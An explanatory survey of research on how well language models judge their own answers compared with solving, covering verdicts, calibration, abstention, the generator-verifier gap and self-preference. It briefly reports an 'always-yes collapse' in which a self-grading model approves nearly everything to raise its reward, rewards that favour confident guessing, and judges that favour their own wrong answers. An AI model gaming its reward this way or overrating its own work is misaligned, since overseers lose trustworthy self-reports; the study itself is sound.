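# Tradeoffs between solving ability and self-judging ability in one neural network

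## What do solving and self-judging mean, and how is each measured?

A language model is a neural network that predicts which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next in a text. It can write out the solution to a problem by producing one token after another. *Solving* is producing an answer, *judging* is deciding whether a given answer is correct, and *self-judging* is judging an answer that the same model produced. The model uses the same weights for both solving and self-judging. These weights are numbers, set during training, that determine what the network computes. Training usually rewards only solving, so researchers ask whether the two abilities compete and how far people can rely on a model to flag its own errors.

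### One network, two roles

The prompt alone determines whether the network solves or judges. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first gave a model a bare question, such as who was the first president of the United States, and sampled an answer. They then gave it a second prompt containing the question, the sampled answer labeled "Proposed Answer", and two options, true and false. They used the probability that the model put on "true", which they called P(True), as its judgment of its own answer. The second prompt didn't mark the answer as the model's own, so the network received it as the same kind of input as text written by someone else.

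*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines solving and judging as functions. A solver $S$ takes a problem $x$ and returns a solution $y$. A judge $V$ takes the pair $(x, y)$ and returns 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect", usually after some written reasoning. In self-judging, $S$ and $V$ use the same weights.

A bare verdict of this kind is the simplest form of self-judging. A critique goes further and names the flaw. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained single models to answer, to give a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer has flaws, and to write critiques. When the problem is to add two six-digit numbers, the verdict is only that the total is wrong, while the critique gives the position of the wrong digit and its correct value. On summaries of passages and on a logic puzzle, selecting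 answers by the models' verdicts gave better answers than selecting by their critiques, so the models could apparently detect flaws that they did not put into words. On addition, selecting by critiques gave better answers.

Self-judging can also take the form of a confidence or a refusal to answer. The model can write out its confidence, such as "80%", or researchers can read it from a probability like P(True). In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) used verdicts to produce refusals. A model answered the same question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. A refusal replaces the answer, whereas a verdict, critique or confidence is given in addition to it, and this difference matters when the model is trained with rewards.

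### How training rewards solving

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make outputs that earned a high reward more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program sets the reward by checking each answer against a reference. When the model produces answers, it is called the *policy*. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR.

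1. The policy samples a group of $G$ answers to the same problem.
2. The program gives each answer a reward $r_i$, 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it does not.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an *advantage*, which compares the answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. An update makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how far one update can move the policy.

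Suppose two answers out of eight are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, the model learns nothing from that problem.

This reward does not measure self-judgment. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines it as 1 when the output matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and points out that a lucky guess therefore scores the same as a well-founded answer, and an abstention the same as an error. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same point about GRPO on school mathematics problems, where any response without the matching number scores zero, so no update pushes the model towards abstaining. The reward does not assess the reasoning either.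 GRPO in this form gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so if a model checks a step wrongly but still reaches the right number, training reinforces the bad check along with the rest of the answer.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train judging as well, changing only the input and the reward. The model read a problem and one of its own answers and gave a verdict, and the program rewarded verdicts that matched the truth. Each batch had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, because a model's own answers tend to be mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later. Solving-only training omits the reward for verdicts.

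### Measuring verdicts

Solving is measured by accuracy, the share of problems that the model gets right. Accuracy is a misleading measure of judging, because if a model solves 90% of problems, a judge that always outputs "correct" is right 90% of the time but detects no errors. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a real case, an "always-yes collapse" in which a model that grades its own outputs during training ends up approving nearly everything.

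Scoring right and wrong answers separately solves this problem. The *acceptance rate on correct answers*, or true positive rate, is $\mathrm{TPR} = \Pr(V = 1 \mid y \text{ correct})$. The *error-detection rate*, or true negative rate, is $\mathrm{TNR} = \Pr(V = 0 \mid y \text{ wrong})$. The table compares two hypothetical judges on 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. One always outputs "correct", and the other accepts 85% of the right answers and rejects 80% of the wrong ones.

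| Measure | How to compute it | Always "correct" | Discerning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | right verdicts / all verdicts | 90% | 84.5% |
| Acceptance rate on correct answers | right answers accepted / all right answers | 100% | 85% |
| Error-detection rate | wrong answers rejected / all wrong answers | 0% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR) / 2 | 50% | 82.5% |
| Precision | right answers accepted / all answers accepted | 90% | 97.5% |
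| Gain from filtering | precision − solving accuracy | 0 points | 7.5 points |

A judge that gives every answer the same verdict can beat a useful judge on plain accuracy when most answers are correct or most are incorrect. Other measures therefore combine the true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct answers the judge accepts, with the true negative rate (TNR), the share of incorrect answers it rejects. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of judges on difficult mathematics, reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two rates, and their harmonic mean, which drops to zero if either rate does. *VerifierBench* (2026) rescales balanced accuracy to TPR + TNR − 100, in percent, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 100.

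The last row of the table shows verifier gain, Lu and colleagues' term for the improvement, in the limit, from resampling answers until the judge accepts one. It is a special case of the *generator-verifier gap*, which *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines as $J(f[w(\hat u_g)]) - J(f)$. This is the average score of solver $f$'s answers after judge $g$ has filtered or reweighted them, minus the average score before.

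Comparing a model's self-judging before and after training requires even more care. If solving accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, a judge that calls every answer correct also becomes 30 points more accurate, without judging any better. The balanced measures correct for this, but the errors themselves also change. Song and colleagues observe that a model that is right 99% of the time probably makes only subtle mistakes. So a lower error-detection rate after training could mean a worse judge or harder errors. Researchers can separate the two by having the new weights judge the old answers and the old weights judge the new ones. Using a fixed set of answers from another model also holds the difficulty steady, but it measures judging in general rather than self-judging.

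### Measuring confidence and refusals

A stated confidence can fail in two ways, and each has its own measure. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and the actual rate of being right: among answers given at 70%, about 70% should be correct. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence, commonly ten, and averages the mismatch:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

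Here acc is the share of right answers in the group and conf the average confidence. The other measure, *AUROC*, ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence $q$ than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(q_{\text{correct}} > q_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(q_{\text{correct}} = q_{\text{wrong}})$$

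Guessing gives 0.5.

If a model that solves 90% of problems attaches "90%" to every answer, its ECE is a perfect 0 but its AUROC is 0.5, because its confidence is well calibrated but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it instead attaches 65% to every right answer and 55% to every wrong one, its ECE is a poor 0.37 and its AUROC is a perfect 1. A simple rescaling would fix the calibration in the second case, but no rescaling could raise the AUROC in the first, where every answer has the same confidence. Many studies also report the *Brier score*, which reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the average of $(q - c)^2$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. The Brier score cannot replace AUROC, because here it is 0.09 in the first case and a worse 0.14 in the second, where the confidences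 separate right from wrong perfectly.

Scoring a model that can abstain requires a rule that gives abstaining some value. Kalai and colleagues propose 1 point for a correct answer, $t$ points for abstaining and 0 for an error, with $t$ stated in the question. Answering then gives a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. Setting $t$ to 0.75 is equivalent to giving 0 for abstaining and deducting 3 points for an error. Plain accuracy corresponds to $t = 0$, and the choice of $t$ can reverse the ranking of two models. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

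### Capacity, incentives or neglect

Poor self-judging in a model that solves well could have three different causes, and they call for different remedies.

One possible reason for a tradeoff is that solving and judging compete for a network's limited capacity, and weights that serve solving may serve judging worse. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) examines which skills a network loses when tasks compete for capacity, using small networks trained on a mixture of simple prediction tasks. A network with room for $N$ features keeps the $N$ with the highest utility, which is the frequency of a feature's task multiplied by the feature's importance within that task. Rare tasks drop out, even ones the network could have learned. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch of a rare task but lost it when the common tasks resumed, while wide networks retained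 it. Judging would be the rare task in a training run that consists almost entirely of solving.

Incentives can compete even in a network with spare capacity, when the reward favours behaviour that harms judgment. The clearest case is accuracy scoring, which favours guessing over "I don't know" because a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and a refusal earns none. Kalai and colleagues add that developers also choose models, data and methods by such scores, which favours guessing even where no single training update does. Another case is the always-yes collapse. When a model's own verdicts set its reward, approving more answers raises the reward without improving any of them.

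Neglect can occur without competition between solving and judging. The reward doesn't depend on judgment, so judgment doesn't improve. Chen and colleagues found something similar when solving-only training changed verdict accuracy by between −4.6 and +4.4 points across three models. A neglected ability can also get worse, because updates for one task change weights that another task uses. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on four tasks in sequence, and its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. Mixing in examples of the old tasks, which the model generated itself, prevented the loss entirely.

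Which diagnosis is plausible depends partly on the form of self-judging. A refusal is part of the graded answer, so a correctness reward affects it directly. That reward does not score a verdict requested in a separate prompt. Training only on solving can still leave the ability to give such verdicts undeveloped, displace it, or damage it through habits that carry over from solving, but it cannot directly reward a wrong verdict.

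Marek and colleagues also demonstrate a way to tell whether a model loses an ability because it lacks capacity or because training did nothing to preserve it. They took small language models already trained on English, trained them further on Spanish, and penalised any change in their predictions on English text. A model with about 20 tokens of earlier training per weight learned Spanish with no loss of English. One with 17,000 tokens per weight had almost no spare capacity, and every gain in Spanish came with some loss of English.

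The equivalent test here is to add practice at judging while holding the network's size, the solving reward and the number of solving steps fixed. If judging practice replaces solving practice, solving may suffer simply from having less of it. If judgment was poor from neglect, the added practice improves it and solving does not fall. If the two abilities compete for capacity, one rises only as the other falls, and the conflict eases in a larger network with the same training. If incentives are the cause, judgment shifts in the rewarded direction, towards more guesses or more approvals. A larger network does not correct this shift, but changing the reward reverses it at the same size.

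Measurements inside the network are weaker evidence. Researchers often check whether two tasks pull the weights in opposing directions, and Huang and colleagues found less of this conflict in larger language models. But *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that such conflicts arise whenever a network learns several tasks and depend little on its capacity. A conflict between solving and judging would therefore not establish that the network lacks capacity.

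## Is checking an answer easier than producing one?

Many methods for training and using language models assume that judging is easier than solving. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) calls this the working premise of RLVR and of sampling many answers and keeping the best. If the premise always held, a model trained only to solve could judge its own work competently without extra training, and a tradeoff between the two abilities would matter less.

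Part of the premise's appeal comes from complexity theory, which studies how many steps a computer needs as problems grow. Completing a large Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a completed grid takes one pass over its rows, columns and boxes. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains, anyone who can check answers can also find them by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the difference between the two tasks is the time the search takes. The P versus NP question is whether a cleverer method can always avoid that search.

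Human memory suggests a similar asymmetry. People often recognise a name in a list that they could not recall unaided, and *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. A model might fail to answer "What is the capital of France?" but still correctly answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" Producing an answer gives the model a chance to go wrong at every token, while judging one only requires a choice between a few tokens.

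Neither analogy shows that checking is easier for a trained network. Complexity theory compares the best possible procedures, while a network runs whatever procedure it has learned, and it may never have learned to check. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* argues that complexity is irrelevant to the extent that a model only retrieves approximate matches from its training text. Many answers also lack a quick check. A completed Sudoku grid contains everything needed to verify it, but a judge given only the answer "42" to a word problem may have to solve the problem again. Recognition helps only if the network has stored something about the fact. Checking can even be harder than producing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* cites work in which models were better at writing test oracles, code that decides whether a program's output is right, than at telling which oracles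 were correct.

### Putting a number on the gap

The generator-verifier gap turns the question into a measurement. For each answer $y$ to a problem $x$, Song and colleagues multiply the solver's probability $f(y \mid x)$ by a weight $w$ that depends on the judge's score $\hat u_g(x,y)$,

$$f[w(\hat u_g)](y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w(\hat u_g(x,y)),$$

and the gap is the resulting gain in average score. With yes-or-no verdicts, the weight is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. If the solver gets a problem right with probability $p$, the gap on that problem is

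$$\text{gap} = \frac{p \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{p \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)(1-\mathrm{TNR})} - p.$$

Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 50% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 600 are right, and the judge accepts 540 of them. It also accepts 200 of the 400 wrong answers. Of the 740 accepted answers, 540 are right, or 73%, which is 13 points higher than the solver's accuracy across all its answers.

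The same calculation can also be done with odds. Before judging, the odds of a right answer are 600 to 400, or 1.5. The judge accepts right answers 1.8 times as often as wrong ones (0.9 / 0.5), which raises the odds to 2.7, or 73%. The gap is therefore positive whenever the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. This condition is easy to meet, since the judge in this example meets it despite missing half the errors.

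The gap also depends on the solver. Song and colleagues account for this with a relative gap, which divides the gap on each problem by the room left for improvement and then averages over problems. The table shows the judge from the example applied to three hypothetical solvers.

| Solver's accuracy | Accepted answers that are right | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 11 points | 14% |
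| 60% | 73% | 13 points | 32% |
| 90% | 94% | 4 points | 42% |

So as the solver improves from 60% to 90%, an unchanged judge appears to get worse by the absolute measure and better by the relative one.

### Early measurements

In December 2024, Song and colleagues measured the gap on base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Base models have only been through pretraining, in which they learn to predict large amounts of text. Each model produced 128 answers to every problem and judged each answer once. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models had gaps of zero or below with nearly every judging prompt, even though they solved some of the problems. With a prompt that asked for written reasoning and a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining, but the absolute gap did not.

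The gap also depended on the judging prompt. Scores from different prompts correlated only weakly, and combining them increased the gap. For Qwen-2 72B, no single prompt gave a gap above about 2.5 points, but keeping only answers that passed three kinds of check gave a gap of 3.65. A small gap can therefore result from a poor prompt, not only from a model that judges poorly.

The type of task mattered more than the analogy with complexity theory suggests. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 72B solved 9%, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17 points. The 7B model solved 2% and gained nothing from filtering, although checking a grid is simple. After seeing the results, Song and colleagues suspected that most models' pretraining text contains many examples of checking mathematics but few of checking Sudoku. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 72B was right 41% of the time, and filtering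 changed this by less than a point. They think answering and judging a trivia question depend on the same stored fact, so a model without that fact can do neither.

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues compared solving, verdicts and critiques by measuring how much each form of judging improved the choice between two answers. The generator score is the average quality of one answer. The discriminator score is the quality of whichever of two answers the model's verdicts favour. For the critique score, the model criticises both answers, a person decides whether the criticisms are valid and how severe they are, and the score is the quality of the answer with the milder criticism. The differences between these scores are the generator-discriminator, generator-critique and critique-discriminator gaps.

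This method puts all three abilities on one scale. It also compares answers to the same question, so a judge cannot do well just by noticing which questions are hard. The discriminator score exceeded the generator score except on tasks that a model could not do at all. Larger models wrote summaries whose flaws were harder to find, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved even faster. On summaries, their critiques still lagged behind their verdicts by about the same amount at every size. These models had learned to judge from human demonstrations, so the results show what one network can do when trained in both tasks, but not how much of its ability to judge comes from learning to solve.

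West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, seem to contradict this picture. They proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work without a matching ability to understand it. Their hypothesis compares models with people. If $\mathbf g$ measures performance at generating and $\mathbf u$ performance at understanding on a task $t$, then

$$\mathbf g(\text{human}, t) = \mathbf g(\text{model}, t) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf u(\text{human}, t) - \mathbf u(\text{model}, t) > \epsilon.$$

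Under the paradox, a person who generates as well as a model should understand clearly better than the model does. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or both beat people at producing responses but trailed them at picking the right response from a list. Because the paradox compares models with people, a model can fit it and still judge better than it solves. In the image tests, for example, judging models scored higher than image generators but lower than people.

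In the same experiments, GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article 100% of the time when the alternatives were off topic, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. A model's own wrong answers are usually on topic, which may be why *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* found that several models were no more reliable at choosing among their own answers than at producing a first one.

### A bound on errors

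*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in one precise sense, producing valid text is harder than judging it. A base model $\hat p$ assigns a probability to each of a finite set of plausible texts, some valid ($\mathcal V$) and the rest errors ($\mathcal E$). The training distribution $p$ contains only valid texts. In the judging task, half the cases are valid texts drawn from $p$ and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. The model judges a text $x$ valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal E|$.

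Let $\mathrm{err}$ be the probability that the model generates an error, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ the share of judging cases it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta.$$

A model that misjudges 20% of cases must generate errors at least 40% of the time, minus the two correction terms.

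For the proof, let $\mathcal A$ be the set of texts above the threshold, and define $\delta = |\hat p(\mathcal A) - p(\mathcal A)|$.

1. Because each kind of case makes up half the task, $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the fraction of errors inside $\mathcal A$ plus the training probability of valid texts outside it.
2. Each error inside $\mathcal A$ has a model probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$. The fraction of errors inside $\mathcal A$ is therefore no larger than the probability that the model generates one of them.
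3. The training probability outside $\mathcal A$ exceeds the model's probability outside $\mathcal A$ by at most $\delta$. The latter consists of errors and of valid texts below the threshold, and those valid texts contribute at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$.
4. Adding these up gives $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \le \mathrm{err} + |\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E| + \delta$.

The first correction is small when wrong answers far outnumber valid ones. A question about someone's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the correction is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. For many prompts, the correction is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt.

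The second correction, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at a single threshold. Pretraining pushes it towards zero because, whenever the texts above the threshold have too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a common factor would lower the training loss. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and it satisfies the bound only because its $\delta$ is large. Reinforcement learning can increase $\delta$, so the argument for a small correction applies only to base models.

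The theorem has little bearing on self-judging because its judge has to reject random errors, whereas self-judging involves the errors that the model actually produces. By definition, the theorem's judge accepts any error that the model generates with a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$.

### Facts seen a few times

Kalai and colleagues also derive that, for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. To test how such limited exposure affects solving and judging separately, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open-weight models on ten paraphrases of each. After each pass through the text, they asked the models to supply the facts and to judge proposed answers.

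With too little exposure, the models could neither judge answers nor produce them. With more, they could only judge, and with enough, they could usually do both, although one small model, Phi-4 Mini, never closed the gap between judging and answering. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so it did not show where the gap began or ended.

Later training could reopen the gap. When the models went on to learn unrelated facts, their accuracy at answering questions soon fell sharply, while their accuracy at judging answers declined slowly and levelled off. But the judgments that lasted were not always correct. After Davidson and colleagues trained a model to replace an earlier fact with a new one, it gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

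GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same pattern on real facts. Both models did best on stock index closing prices, which many sources repeat, and worst on winning lottery numbers, which few sources repeat. Basketball scores fell in between. For games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 at low reasoning effort gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Guessing does not explain the difference, because the balanced accuracy of its judgments is 84%. More reasoning effort did not close the gap.

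This finding need not conflict with the near-zero gap that Song and colleagues found on trivia, because the two studies gave their judges different answers to assess. Davidson and colleagues showed the model either the true answer or a prepared false one, so the prompt could supply a fact that the model had failed to produce. In the trivia test, the judge saw only answers that the same model had sampled, so it could not select a right answer that was missing from those samples. A model can therefore help people check candidate answers they bring to it, even on questions where it cannot correct itself.

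### Mathematics at the edge of a model's ability

*When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* tests whether a base model recognises valid reasoning better than it produces it. The researchers pre-registered their criteria, fixing them before seeing any results. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights, on 51 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. The model had solved none of these problems in 1,024 attempts at each. The predicted advantage for judging did not appear on any criterion, and the researchers cancelled a planned run with a 7-billion-weight model.

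They then claimed that models of up to 72 billion weights had the same limit. A reviewer found that their test could not detect damaged reasoning, because the researchers had corrupted the reasoning in the solutions but left the final answer visible and measured only the probability of that answer. Follow-up experiments found that the models did respond to faulty reasoning at every size for which the result was confirmed. Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, made yes-or-no verdicts five times better at separating good reasoning from bad. The original negative result still holds, but it applies to a small base model on problems far beyond its ability.

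More capable models have useful judgment on such problems, but they pick a right answer considerably less often than they produce one. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had GPT-5.4-mini answer 86 AIME problems eight times each and then choose among its own answers. The model produced at least one right answer on 47 problems (54.7%) but picked a right answer on only 36 (41.9%). Jain calculates that self-selection recovered 36% of the available improvement. If the baseline is the accuracy of a single attempt, that accuracy was about 35%, so self-selection added roughly 7 percentage points and could have added another 13. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its available improvement.

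Jain also claims that the shortfall widens as models get better at solving, because the stronger solver had the larger shortfall. With only two model families, this could easily be a difference between the families. The results for outside judges also rest on little data. A stronger judge from the other family added 3.5 points and a weaker one subtracted 2.3, which are changes of three and two problems out of 86.

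An informative judge can still do worse than a simple vote. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) sampled four answers per problem from small open-weight models and compared majority voting with selection by a judge. The judge saw each distinct answer once, without the vote counts. Across three sets of mathematics and science problems, a stronger model acting as judge beat the vote by 3.5 to 5.9 points. When the solver judged its own answers with the same prompt, it scored 2.2 to 3.3 points below the vote. The two judges differed both in strength and in whether they were judging their own work, so the results don't show which difference caused the loss.

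Agrawal and colleagues give a condition for when a verdict should overrule a vote. Let $\rho(v)$ be the odds that an answer with $v$ votes is right, and let $\Lambda$ be how many times likelier the judge's verdict is for a right answer than for a wrong one. Replacing a majority answer with $v_m$ votes by a rival with $v_c$ votes pays off only if

$$\Lambda > \frac{\rho(v_m)}{\rho(v_c)}.$$

Suppose answers with three votes are right 75% of the time (odds of 3) and answers with one vote are right 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). To justify overruling the majority, the judge's verdict must be at least 12 times more likely for a right answer than for a wrong one. In the worked example, the ratio was 1.8. That judge raises accuracy by 13 points over a single answer, but using it to overrule the majority would lower accuracy.

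### Why stronger solvers make errors that are harder to detect

How well a judge detects errors depends on the solver as well as the judge. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested every pairing of solver and judge among 15 models, from 2 billion weights up to GPT-4o, on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. As solvers got stronger, judges accepted slightly more of the right answers but detected far fewer of the wrong ones. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors made by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those made by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues measured error detection on problems where every solver had made at least one mistake, so harder problems do not explain the drop.

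A drop of this size nearly eliminates the benefit of judging. If the solver is 60% accurate and the judge accepts 90% of right answers, as in the worked example, the gap is 21 points when the judge detects 68% of errors but only 2 points when it detects 17%.

Weak solvers contradict themselves or make other surface errors, so a judge can reject their solutions without following the whole argument. A strong solver might overlook one case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution looks sound. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern by reading examples. They then had a separate model look for surface errors in solutions from all 15 solvers, and it found fewer errors the stronger the solver was.

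Judges are also limited by their own solving ability. They often solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the proposed one. On hard problems their own solution is more often wrong, and they then reject a correct answer. Mistakes in the judge's own solution appeared in 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. Judges that solved more problems were generally more accurate, but on hard mathematics their balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%.

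Checking an answer is hardly a separate and easier task when the judge does it by working out its own answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) measured how much a judge gains from seeing candidate answers to questions about videos, compared with answering alone. The gain shrank as the judge's solving accuracy rose. A strong solver can therefore be a good judge mainly because it can answer the question itself.

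Recent models can still catch errors on very difficult questions if the judge is strong enough. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tested pairs of models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. One model defended its answers while the other challenged them. When Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, the answers Haiku accepted were right 15% of the time, 7 percentage points below the rate for those it did not accept. Haiku tended to challenge answers on subjects it partly understood and accept those it could not assess at all. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged GPT-5.5, the answers Gemini accepted were right 59% of the time, 28 points above the rate for the others.

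## Is a model worse at spotting its own mistakes than other models' mistakes?

A model is often worse at spotting its own mistakes than other models' mistakes, for three reasons. A *shared blind spot* is a gap in the model's knowledge or skill that causes the same error when it solves and when it judges. *Self-preference* is a tendency to favour answers that resemble the model's own writing, whether they are right or wrong. *Commitment* is a tendency to judge an answer more leniently just after giving it than when the same answer appears in a new conversation.

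Researchers need different comparisons to test for shared blind spots, self-preference and commitment. For shared blind spots, they give several judges the same wrong answers and hide who wrote them. Self-preference should also raise a judge's opinion of its own right answers, so they can test for it by including those. For commitment, they have the same judge assess the same answer and change only where it appears in the conversation.

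### Shared blind spots

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open-weight models on questions about medical images and collected 20,394 wrong answers from them. Each model then judged all of these answers in new conversations that did not reveal which model had written each answer. Since all the answers were wrong, a model made a mistake whenever it accepted one.

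Raw acceptance rates from this experiment could mislead. A lenient judge accepts many errors, including its own, and some models make errors that fool every judge. Jin and colleagues separated these influences with a mixed-effects logistic model, a regression that estimates them all together:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{accept})}{1-\Pr(\text{accept})} = \alpha_v + \gamma_g + \delta_d + \beta_v \cdot \text{self} + u$$

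Here $\alpha_v$ is the leniency of judge $v$, $\gamma_g$ is how easily model $g$'s errors pass, and $\delta_d$ is the effect of the dataset. The random effects $u$ adjust for individual questions, inputs and question-judge pairs. The variable "self" is 1 when the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. So $\beta_v$ measures the judge's extra leniency towards its own errors after adjusting for the other terms, and $e^{\beta_v}$ is the corresponding odds ratio.

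Suppose model A accepts 80% of its own errors (odds of 4) and 60% of model B's (odds of 1.5), a ratio of about 2.7 between the odds. If B's odds of accepting A's errors are also 2.7 times its odds of accepting its own, A's errors are harder to detect. If B accepts both kinds equally often, difficulty cannot explain why A accepts more of its own errors.

All six judges were more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors from other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. A judge that accepts half of other models' errors would accept about 70% of its own at the lowest ratio and about 90% at the highest.

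A model that generally prefers its own answers could produce the same result, so Jin and colleagues ran a second test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table's last two columns show how much more often each judge accepted its own answers than other models' answers, after adjustment.

| Judge | Odds ratio for own errors | Extra acceptance, wrong answers | Extra acceptance, right answers |
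|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 points | 13.1 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 points | 10.0 points |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 points | 12.9 points |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 points | 14.0 points |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 points | 4.8 points |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 points | 8.1 points |

On average, the advantage was 7.1 points larger for wrong answers, but three models account for that difference. MedGemma had the highest odds ratio in the first test, yet in the second it favoured its own right answers as much as its wrong ones.

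Evidence from larger models is more mixed. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solved olympiad-level problems, mathematicians labeled 1,860 steps from the solutions, and the same three models judged those steps. Gemini detected errors least often in its own solutions, as expected if a model tends to miss the same errors when judging as when solving. However, GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions rather than its own, and all three judges, including Claude, detected Claude's errors most easily. Gemini's errors may just be harder to find, since stronger solvers tend to make subtler ones.

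The three models were still useful judges of their own work. On most problems, they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had solved correctly. Accepting every step would have made these two shares equal, so the models must have rejected more wrong steps than correct ones on those problems.

If blind spots matter, a second judge should help more when it differs from the solver. Lu and colleagues found that judging helped less as the solver's and judge's typical solutions became more similar. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from the second model being a better reviewer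 rather than from its being different from the solver.

### Preference for the model's own answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. If $r_{kj}$ is the place that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer, with 1 the best, the self-preference of $j$ on that question is

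$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}.$$

On average, the judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, so an answer the others put fifth would typically come slightly above fourth in its author's ranking. All eight favoured their own answers, including the ones whose answers the others ranked among the worst.

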